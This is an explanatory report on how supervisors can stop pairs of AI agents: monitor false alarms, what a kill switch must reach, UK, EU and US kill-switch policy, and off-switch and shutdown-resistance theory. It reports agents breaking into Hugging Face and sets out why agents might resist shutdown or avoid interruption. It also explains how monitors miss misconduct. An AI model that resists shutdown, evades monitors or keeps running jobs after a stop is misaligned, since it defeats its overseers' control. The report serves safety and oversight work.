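People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, a habit researchers call disuse. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the system before anyone had tested it independently. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it still missed two-thirds of cases.

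Whether to stop on an alarm depends on what a needless stop would cost. If $H$ is the harm that a justified stop prevents and $C$ is the cost of a needless one, stopping makes sense when

$$qH > (1-q)C$$

With $q$ at 17%, the harm has to be about five times as large as the cost. A false order to sell a company's shares would easily meet that threshold, but a slightly odd sentence in a draft report would not.

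The supervisor can also make $C$ smaller by pausing the agents instead of ending their conversation. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the check blocks the single action and the agent looks for another way. A person gets involved after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps, whose company JetStream sells software for controlling agents, compares shutting down a whole system over one faulty agent to closing an assembly plant over one machine. The comparison is fair when the other agents don't depend on the faulty one, but in a pair, the other agent nearly always does.

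According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI now requires its staff to pause an agent after an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a sensible default because staff who are still unsure must pause the agent instead of waiting longer. But at five seconds a turn, two agents could take 360 turns in those 30 minutes.

### Monitors that direct attention

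An automated monitor can read every turn without getting tired and flag the few that a person should check. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic also examined real sessions flagged by its safety system. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may be doing different work.

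Monitors miss some misconduct, so a supervisor shouldn't take the absence of an alert as proof that all is well. This mistake is hard to avoid. In a small study that Sánchez cites, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI aid had failed to mark. They found a median of 71% of these cancers without the aid, but only 39% when they could see its prompts.

Such an aid can still be worth having if it flags enough of the problems. Suppose a person alone would catch 71% of all problems, but with a monitor acts on everything it flags and catches 39% of the rest. If the monitor flags a share $a$ of the problems, the total caught is $a + 0.39(1-a)$, which exceeds 71% once $a$ is above about 52%. A monitor that flags less than half of the problems could therefore leave the supervisor catching fewer than they would alone. The 71% and 39% figures come from mammograms, so the threshold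 for agent pairs could be quite different.

Pairs of agents are also harder to monitor. Anthropic's check compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for, and it doesn't see the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. But when one agent gives work to another, the instruction is labelled as a user's message, which makes the work look authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the work when the first agent hands it over. The same problem would arise in CAMEL, so a monitor for such a pair needs to distinguish a person's messages from an agent's.

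To catch drift, a monitor also needs something to compare the conversation with. Phipps says that JetStream's software compares agents' reasoning and messages with approved behaviour, and would flag an agent that schedules flights if it tried to order computers. A gradual change would presumably be harder to detect than one this abrupt.

Early warnings are useful only if someone acts on them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It made this claim after the incident had led it to overhaul its response to such alerts, so the claim is weaker evidence than a warning at the time would have been.

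### False assurance, or a workable check?

Some argue that a human in the loop offers false assurance when agents work at machine speed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write of an "illusion of accountability", and the evidence for this illusion is fairly strong. People approved dangerous commands, felt confident even though they had missed defects, and felt in control while approving actions that nobody had requested. An organisation that relies on the person who clicks "approve" may be worse off than one that knows it has no effective check, because the first will give its agents more freedom.

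The opposing view is that review still works if people only have to judge consequential actions, such as payments. Speed then matters much less because the payment waits until the supervisor answers, so the 78 seconds in the earlier example never start. A supervisor who gets three requests a day can also spend ten minutes on each.

Some of the evidence supports this. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. In a third version of Yan's experiment, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. Participants in this version blocked 53.9% of the overreach, close to the 59.6% blocked by those who decided on all 18 actions. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes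 changes to live systems themselves.

Cutting the number of requests isn't enough. The people with standing rules in Yan's experiment also saw fewer requests, about 11 on average, yet they approved a larger share of the overreach they were asked about. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated a supervisor who becomes more likely to approve with each request, and found that fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The designs it tested needed an average of 0.75 requests per ordinary task, which a person could manage. A rule that covered only large payments failed when an agent made many small ones, but a limit on the total fixed this.

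Supervisors also need to understand what they are asked to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial systems show a raw command on a single line, which people without technical knowledge usually can't judge. A plain description, such as "transfer $4,000 to a new account, which cannot be undone", gives them a much better chance of judging the request correctly.

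The second view seems right for agents with a few dangerous tools, if the requests for approval are rare and clear. The first is right about supervisors who must approve a steady stream of routine commands or watch fast agents talk. A developer can check which situation applies by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request that does nothing if approved, as in Anthropic's test, and counting how many the supervisor refuses. If the supervisor approves most of them, asking for more approvals will probably make matters worse.

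## What must a kill switch reach, and what do governments require?

A supervisor can stop only what the kill switch reaches. If two agents only exchange text, the supervisor can easily stop them by ending the program that carries their messages, which leaves only a transcript. Each tool the agents gain adds something that can continue after the conversation ends.

### Adding tools one at a time

Suppose the stock trader and the programmer from the earlier example get their tools one by one, and each time the supervisor only ends the outer program.

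The first tool lets the agents trade through a broker. The program puts their orders in a queue, and a separate process sends them to the broker. The kill switch must also empty this queue, because the process runs without the models and will still send any orders waiting when the supervisor ends the conversation.

The broker accepts orders only from someone with a valid credential, such as a password or an access key. The agents' key still works after the conversation ends, so any program that holds a copy can keep trading.

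Next, the programmer gets a server to run code on. Once the agents have started a job there, such as CAMEL's trading bot, which runs a check every minute, the job can continue without them. If the supervisor ends the conversation at 6 p.m. and doesn't look at the server until 9 a.m. the next day, the bot will have made 900 more checks and perhaps some trades.

The agents may also save notes for later conversations. These are harmless while no agents are running, but a new pair that reads them may carry on with the old plan, as one of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. The supervisor should lock the notes until a person has read them, rather than delete them, which would destroy evidence.

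Finally, the developer may run several copies of the pair, each watching different shares. Stopping one copy leaves the others running, possibly with the same key and notes. If the agents can start new copies themselves, the supervisor's list of copies may be incomplete. Large AI systems have this problem too. Axios notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run on many computers at once.

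An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. Before an emergency, the developer therefore needs a list of everything the agents can reach.

### A payment sent just before the stop

The same article gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system shortly before someone stops it. Suppose one of two agents pays a company's invoices and orders a transfer of $4,000 to a supplier's new account. Five seconds later, the supervisor realises the account is wrong and ends the conversation.

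If the instruction is still in the company's own queue, the supervisor can delete it and no money moves. If the bank has accepted the instruction but not completed it, the company must ask the bank to cancel. If the bank has completed the transfer, the company can only ask for its money back, and a fraudster will not return it.

A very thorough kill switch could make the second case worse. If it revokes the company's only credential for the bank, nobody can send the cancellation. The people who clean up need separate access that the kill switch doesn't revoke.

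A new pair could also repeat the payment if the stop came before the program recorded the bank's answer. Giving each payment a unique reference that the bank will accept only once prevents this.

The simplest protection is a delay. If the program holds every payment for ten minutes, the supervisor can cancel any payment the agents ordered in the ten minutes before the stop. Ten minutes is far longer than the average delay of 78 seconds in the earlier example. A delay suits some tools much better than others, because few suppliers would mind waiting ten minutes for their money but a stock trader would.

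### Pausing, ending, revoking and undoing

People use "stop" for at least four different things: pausing the agents so they can resume later, ending the conversation for good, cancelling jobs on other servers, and revoking access keys. Pausing or ending the conversation does not cancel the jobs or revoke the keys.

Revoking access takes away the agents' credentials or network connections. Unlike ending the conversation, this also disables jobs and copies that the supervisor doesn't know about, provided they need the same access. Undoing the agents' actions, such as a change to a customer record, depends on an accurate log. Some effects can't be undone, such as people having read a public post before the supervisor deleted it.

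Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that combines several of these. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

An agent's credentials can also be set to expire automatically, as Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Suppose the trading bot's key lasts an hour and only the outer program can renew it. After the supervisor ends that program, the forgotten bot can make at most 60 more checks that reach the broker, and about 30 on average, instead of 900 by the next morning.

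In an emergency, the supervisor should probably revoke the agents' access first, then end the conversation, and repair the damage last. For a suspicious sentence in a draft, a pause is enough.

### "Pull the plug": the British advice

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, ahead of formal guidance. The advice followed several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* mentions a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents' actions involved real people or organisations.

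Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest account. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately, and warns that this may take more than stopping the agents' own process. Organisations should also be able to restrict the agents' network access quickly and cut their connection to the infrastructure that runs the models.

A company often runs the outer program on its own computers while the models run in a provider's data centre. Cutting the connection between them stops further replies to every pair that uses it, including copies that the supervisor has forgotten. The trading bot would keep running, though, because it no longer needs a model. Cutting the server's network access would stop the bot from reaching the broker. Neither cut would cancel an order that the broker has already received.

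Much of the NCSC's advice concerns preparation. It recommends that agents have no network access by default, except for the connections they need. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, so that an operator can revoke one agent's access without locking out staff. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and outside services, can add the credential to each request, so the agent never has the credential and can't pass it on. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are there to intervene.

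The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the NCSC, had given similar advice in May in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access. Neither document is legally binding, but they are more specific about what a stop must reach than any of the legal measures below.

### The stand-down drill

A kill switch that nobody has tried may not work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and have no access to any system. Agents should get no access to real systems until they pass the drill.

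The article calls for testing the agents while they work as a team, and cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason. Testing one agent alone can't show whether its partner will continue the unfinished job.

For the trading pair, a drill might use a test account with imaginary money. The supervisor waits until an order is in the queue, the bot is running and a second pair is working from the same notes, then presses the button mid-turn. An hour later, somebody searches the broker's records for orders that arrived after the stop, checks whether the old key still works, and looks for running jobs. The agents' report that they have stopped shouldn't count as evidence. The drill could end with a restart, to see whether a new pair returns to the old plan.

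The article recommends ensuring that agents "obey" an order to stop, but notes that a convincing instruction does little if the agent can still use its tools. The second point matters more, because an agent that would continue if it could but has lost access to its tools is less dangerous than one that agrees to stop but leaves a job running.

Passing a few drills proves less than it seems to. Suppose the kill switch fails a fraction $f$ of the time, independently in each drill. The chance that $n$ drills all succeed is $(1-f)^n$, so after $n$ successes the data can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above

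$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 20 successful drills, that limit is about 14%. It falls below 5% only after 59. Most organisations will not run that many, so they should make the ones they do run difficult.

### What the law requires

As of early October 2026, the European Union had passed a law requiring a way to stop some AI systems, but the requirement did not yet apply. The American measures were two bills and an order to study the question.

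| Measure | Whom it binds | What must be stoppable | Who may order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | The high-risk system | The person who oversees it | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Companies with large revenue from very expensive models | The model, and access for particular users | The company or, after an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced; no vote |
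| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | Sellers of advanced models | The model | The company | Attempt to fast-track it failed |
| California's Executive Order N-9-26 | State agencies | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Recommendations due on 16 November |

Neither Article 14 nor the House bill mentions conversations between agents, and published accounts of the other two do not indicate that they do. All four could still affect a pair of agents through the model they run on or the work they do.

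**The European Union.** Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Providers must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias.

Whether this covers a pair of agents depends on what they do. Two agents that screen job applicants would probably count as high-risk, unlike two that write a sonnet. The phrase "a safe state" suggests that a button that leaves an operation half-finished may not be good enough. The law doesn't define a safe state for a payment on its way to a bank.

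These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

**The House bill.** Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The disclosure therefore can't have inspired the bill, though press reports connected the two.

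The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down altogether.

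A person supervising a pair of agents would have no duties under the bill unless they worked for such a company. They would gain a safeguard, because the provider could suspend their account if they lost control of the agents. Suspension would not stop the trading bot or cancel any queued orders, because the bill covers models and access to them, not the effects of agents' earlier actions.

Under the proposed bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response to an incident, up to a shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred", but broader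 in that an incident need not hurt anyone. Incidents would include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, hiding an action from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

That last category could include harmful drift and some harmless drift. Read literally, it covers, for example, a customer agent that departs from its role and starts selling lithium cells. The requirement that the response be proportionate should prevent a shutdown in that case.

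The definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of a structured test. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's servers was no longer part of the test, but the text doesn't settle this. The duty to have a working kill switch would apply either way, since it doesn't depend on an incident.

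A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours of an order but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The tracking site PolicyRisk shows no roll-call vote on the bill, H.R. 9917, although eight members cosponsored it between 1 and 5 October.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, says his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul did so. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. The Senate can still take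 up the bill in the usual way.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists two related bills in the House. Tom Kean Jr introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. It may be the most relevant to agent pairs because it covers agents rather than models.

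**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed executive order N-9-26 (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*) on 18 September. The Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services must recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including how to require an emergency shutoff. The order itself doesn't require any company to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). On 23 September, the governor's office named experts to help (*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

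In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm. The recommendations could lead to a special legislative session. They may also add loss of control to the incidents that companies must report, since current state law sets a high threshold for reporting.

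### Who should press the button?

IT Brew asks whether the decision to shut down AI inside a company's software belongs to the vendor or the customer's head of IT. The two American bills differ on a similar question. Kennedy's bill would leave the switch to the developers, while Lieu and Moran's would let the government order its use.

A developer can see what its model is doing and act within seconds, but loses revenue while the model is off. A government official has less reason to protect that revenue, but must establish what happened and consult two colleagues before acting. Lieu and Moran's arrangement therefore seems better, because it lets the company act first and keeps the government as a backup.

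Gulf News suggests that an organisation agree in advance who may stop its agents and who may approve a restart. A needless pause usually does little harm, so anyone who watches the agents should be able to order one. Restarting them before someone has checked the queue and the notes could repeat the problem, so fewer people should be able to approve a restart.

### Would a shutdown do more harm than good?

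Businesses and public services increasingly depend on a few models. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt their work overnight. Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions.

The House bill partly addresses this. Its thresholds exclude most small developers, and the Secretary must consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version. But a hospital whose software runs on a covered model would still lose that software in a full shutdown. The hospital would also be at fault if it hadn't planned a backup.

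How much a stop shuts down also matters. In the earlier example of false alarms, stopping made sense only if it would prevent harm of about five times the cost of a needless stop. Suppose that suspending one account costs $1,000 and shutting down a popular model costs $50 million. Suspending the account is then worthwhile if it prevents about $5,000 of harm, while shutting down the model would have to prevent about $250 million. When a pair of agents goes wrong, the right response is nearly always to stop only that pair.

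### Can anyone stop a model that runs everywhere?

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out in ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares using a universal switch to shutting down the internet, according to IT Brew. A developer can stop the copies of a model on its own servers, but not those that others have downloaded.

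This objection is strong against any promise of a universal kill switch, but weak against a switch that covers only what its owner controls. Rebholz himself recommends that companies control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security tells ITPro that a required kill switch would not make AI secure, but would set an emergency baseline for the largest developers. A supervisor with two agents on one server needs an even more limited switch.

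Control over hardware could reach further. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so withdrawing the licence would cut off the computing power. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to cooperate.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the concern that a capable model might resist being switched off. Revoking credentials or network access at least doesn't require the model's cooperation.

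Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski at the University of Surrey warn that Britain could lose access to models run abroad, a risk they call the "foreign kill switch". They recommend running advanced models locally and negotiating guarantees of access between governments. But if a local copy can keep running through a foreign shutdown, its developer can't stop it in an emergency, so whoever runs it will need their own kill switch.

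## Would the agents accept being stopped?

If two agents can only exchange text, a supervisor can stop them from outside the conversation whether or not they accept it. Once they have tools, one of them might interfere with the kill switch before anyone presses it, so it helps to know whether an agent would have a reason to do so.

### A reason to avoid interruption

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits the researcher Stephen Omohundro with the usual argument for why an agent would resist being switched off. An agent that picks whichever action best serves its goal will usually fail at that goal if somebody switches it off, so avoiding the switch serves almost any goal. As Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't require the agent to have a survival instinct.

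Later work makes the argument more precise. *The shutdown problem* (2024), a philosophy paper, proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even at a cost. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a related "no-go" result for agents that simply maximise expected reward and see only part of their surroundings. (A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

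All of this concerns agents that choose actions by their expected results. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. A chat agent working on a long task may still behave as if it followed one, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will.

Two agents that can only write text would have few ways to resist being stopped, even if they had a reason to. They could only try to influence the supervisor through what they write, for example by leaving the alarming part out of a plan.

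### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent would leave its off switch alone. In their game, an agent is considering an action, and a person can switch the agent off. The agent's only aim is to benefit that person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them. It can act at once and bypass the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

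Suppose the agent is considering launching the trading bot. It thinks the launch has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 to its owner and a 0.1 probability of being worth −20. The owner knows which value is correct.

| Agent's choice | If the action is good (90%) | If the action is bad (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | +10 | 0 | 9 |

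Deferring is worth two points more than acting because the person prevents the one outcome in ten that would lose 20 points. The agent loses nothing by waiting, since the person allows every good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

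The result depends on why the person uses the switch. If lightning switched the agent off half the time, whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth 3.5 points, and the agent would do better to act at once.

### Unreliable supervisors and overconfident agents

Now suppose the person gets it wrong with probability $e$, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

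$$0.9 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.1 \times 20\,e = 9 - 11e$$

$e$ must be below 2/11, or about 18%, for this to beat the 7 points for acting. The agent's decision depends on its own estimate of the error rate, so a supervisor's actual care makes no difference if the agent believes they are careless.

More generally, let $p$ be the agent's confidence that the action is good, $G$ the gain if it is and $L$ the loss if it isn't. As long as acting looks better than doing nothing, the agent has a reason to defer only if

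$$e < \frac{(1-p)L}{pG + (1-p)L}$$

If the agent in the example were 99% confident instead of 90%, the limit would fall from 18% to about 2%. An agent that was completely certain would have no reason to defer to anyone who ever made a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the agent must estimate an imperfect person's preferences from a signal, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

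An overconfident agent can get worse results by bypassing its supervisor. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome is 90%, but the agent believes it is 99%, and the supervisor is wrong 5% of the time. The agent bypasses the supervisor and earns 7 points on average, but it would have earned 8.45 by deferring.

This could easily happen in an agent pair. If one agent proposes the launch at 90% confidence and its partner agrees, the first agent's confidence might rise to 99%, even if the partner is a copy whose agreement adds little evidence. The first agent would then have a reason to bypass a supervisor it would otherwise have consulted.

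Making agents very unsure of themselves isn't a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value for the person, and that the loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from. Such an agent would presumably also ask for approval more often, which would make approval fatigue worse.

The single error rate hides a distinction that matters for supervision. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the person's reliability differ between good and bad actions. If the supervisor blocks a share $e_g$ of good actions and allows a share $e_b$ of bad ones, deferring in the example is worth

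$$9(1-e_g) - 2e_b$$

A supervisor who approves everything has $e_g = 0$ and $e_b = 1$, so deferring is worth 7, the same as acting. If the supervisor instead blocks every bad action and a quarter of the good ones, deferring is worth only 6.75. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the cautious supervisor but not the one who approves everything, even though approving everything offers no protection. Real supervisors often miss problems, so the fact that an agent always waits for approval is weak evidence that the approval helps.

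An agent probably should ignore the switch sometimes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, in which a big red button would be a bad idea. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that the best-performing robot obeys every order only if the person is rational. But that robot also has to judge correctly when the person is wrong. A developer who isn't sure it can do this may reasonably accept worse performance in exchange for obedience.

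### What if the agent is wrong about what it wants?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes what may be the most serious objection. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) The theorem assumes that the agent reasons correctly about what the person might want, but people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong inside the agent.

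In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a gamble that gains 2 or loses 50, with equal chances. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it believes the gamble yields either 2 or 54. Both outcomes look better to this agent than the safe option, so nothing the person says can change its choice. It also won't obey an order to shut down, because it expects to gain by continuing. The 50-point loss occurs in 5% of games, which lowers the average score across all games by 2.5 points, more than the person could gain even if everything else went perfectly.

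Making the agent shut down automatically, without weighing whether to, solves this version of the problem. The person orders the safe option and stops any agent that gambles anyway, which yields an average of 0.9 points. But the losses return if the faulty agent can avoid reaching the point where the button works.

Carey also tried to remove the motive for avoiding the button. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy agents shut down too, which makes them useless. Another approach gives the agent the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if it brings even a slight gain, such as freeing up the computing power that the button uses. Carey calls the off-switch theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and this seems right.

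### Private knowledge and misheard answers

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In one example, a person wants an agent to delete some files, and the agent gets the code for this from a second agent. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code suits the old or new version. All four combinations are equally likely.

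| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which averages 1 point. The pair averages 1.75 points if the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. Both receive the same points, so the agent isn't working against the person. It acts alone because the person can't see the code, and following their answer sometimes leads to a worse result than not asking.

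If the agent told the person which code it has, the person could allow only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that one side can safely make every decision if the other can pass on everything it has observed. But they also show that partial communication can make an agent defer less, as can giving the person more information. A one-line summary of a 40-turn conversation is partial communication, so improving it slightly won't necessarily make the agents more willing to wait.

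Neth worries that the agent may misread the answer. In one of his examples, an assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks her benefit is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Rob understands her answer. But he might mistake a "no" for a "yes" or the reverse. By the same arithmetic as before, asking stops being worthwhile once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 1.2%. This is a realistic worry for chat agents, because a supervisor's message can look just like one from the conversation partner.

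Neth adds that an agent may not value the answer. The off-switch theorem relies on a result about the value of information, which holds for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. This objection seems less pressing for today's agents than misheard answers, since few of them make such calculations explicitly.

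The game also leaves out any loss from waiting. A faultless supervisor adds two points in the trading example, so the agent has no reason to ask if the delay loses more than two points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person is the agent's only source of information in their game. With another source, an agent might disable the switch first, find out whether the action is good, and then decide whether to take it.

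### Does being stopped teach an agent to avoid it?

Even an agent that accepts a stop today might learn to avoid situations in which it gets stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box in a warehouse and 1 point for carrying one in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and brings it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, though nobody intended the shutdowns to teach it that.

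"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To make this possible, the paper treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether an agent meets the definition then depends on how it learns.

Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, the agent moves the entry towards the reward $r$ it has just received plus the value of the new situation $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

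$$\text{Q-learning:} \quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa:} \quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best next action, even if an interruption forces the agent to take a different one. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so the reward lost to interruptions lowers its estimates. Suppose one route gives 1 point per step but exposes the agent to interruptions, while another gives 0.9 points per step without interruptions. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first route is worth 2 points in total if the agent is never interrupted, and the second is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the first route's value falls below 1.75, and Sarsa learns to prefer the second.

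Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which it updates its table using an action drawn from the agent's normal behaviour instead of the forced one. They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that could learn any predictable environment governed by computable rules. They leave open whether policy search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. This matters for chat agents because reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on such methods.

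The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so the stop button can't work every time at first. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to one, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stops after a million steps. A smaller constant would lower this rate, but even 1% would be too high for a system that moves money.

### When one agent's interruption changes another

An agent may also learn from stops aimed at its partner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in front, often takes over from his car to brake, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, since the small penalty for this is less than what it loses when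 Adam brakes. As a result, Adam is afraid to brake when it snows, even though his brakes still work.

Using a safely interruptible method in each car separately wouldn't prevent this. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore use a different standard, under which interruptions must not change what the agents learn from any given step and must leave them able to explore.

They prove that agents meet this standard if each sees what all the others do, explores enough, and uses a suitable method such as Q-learning. An interruption may change which actions the agents take, but the same combination of actions still brings the same reward. Agents that see only their own actions do not meet it, even in a very simple game. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 and score a point if they match. If someone often forces the second agent to pick 1, the first sees only that its 0s score less often.

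The remedy is to tell every agent when an interruption has occurred and exclude that step from what they learn from. This works in the paper's model because interruptions don't depend on how the step turned out. But a supervisor usually stops the agents because something has just gone wrong. If the developer discarded those steps, the remaining record would make risky plans look safer than they are.

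### From learning algorithms to chat agents

None of these results applies directly within a single conversation, because a chat agent's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it talks.

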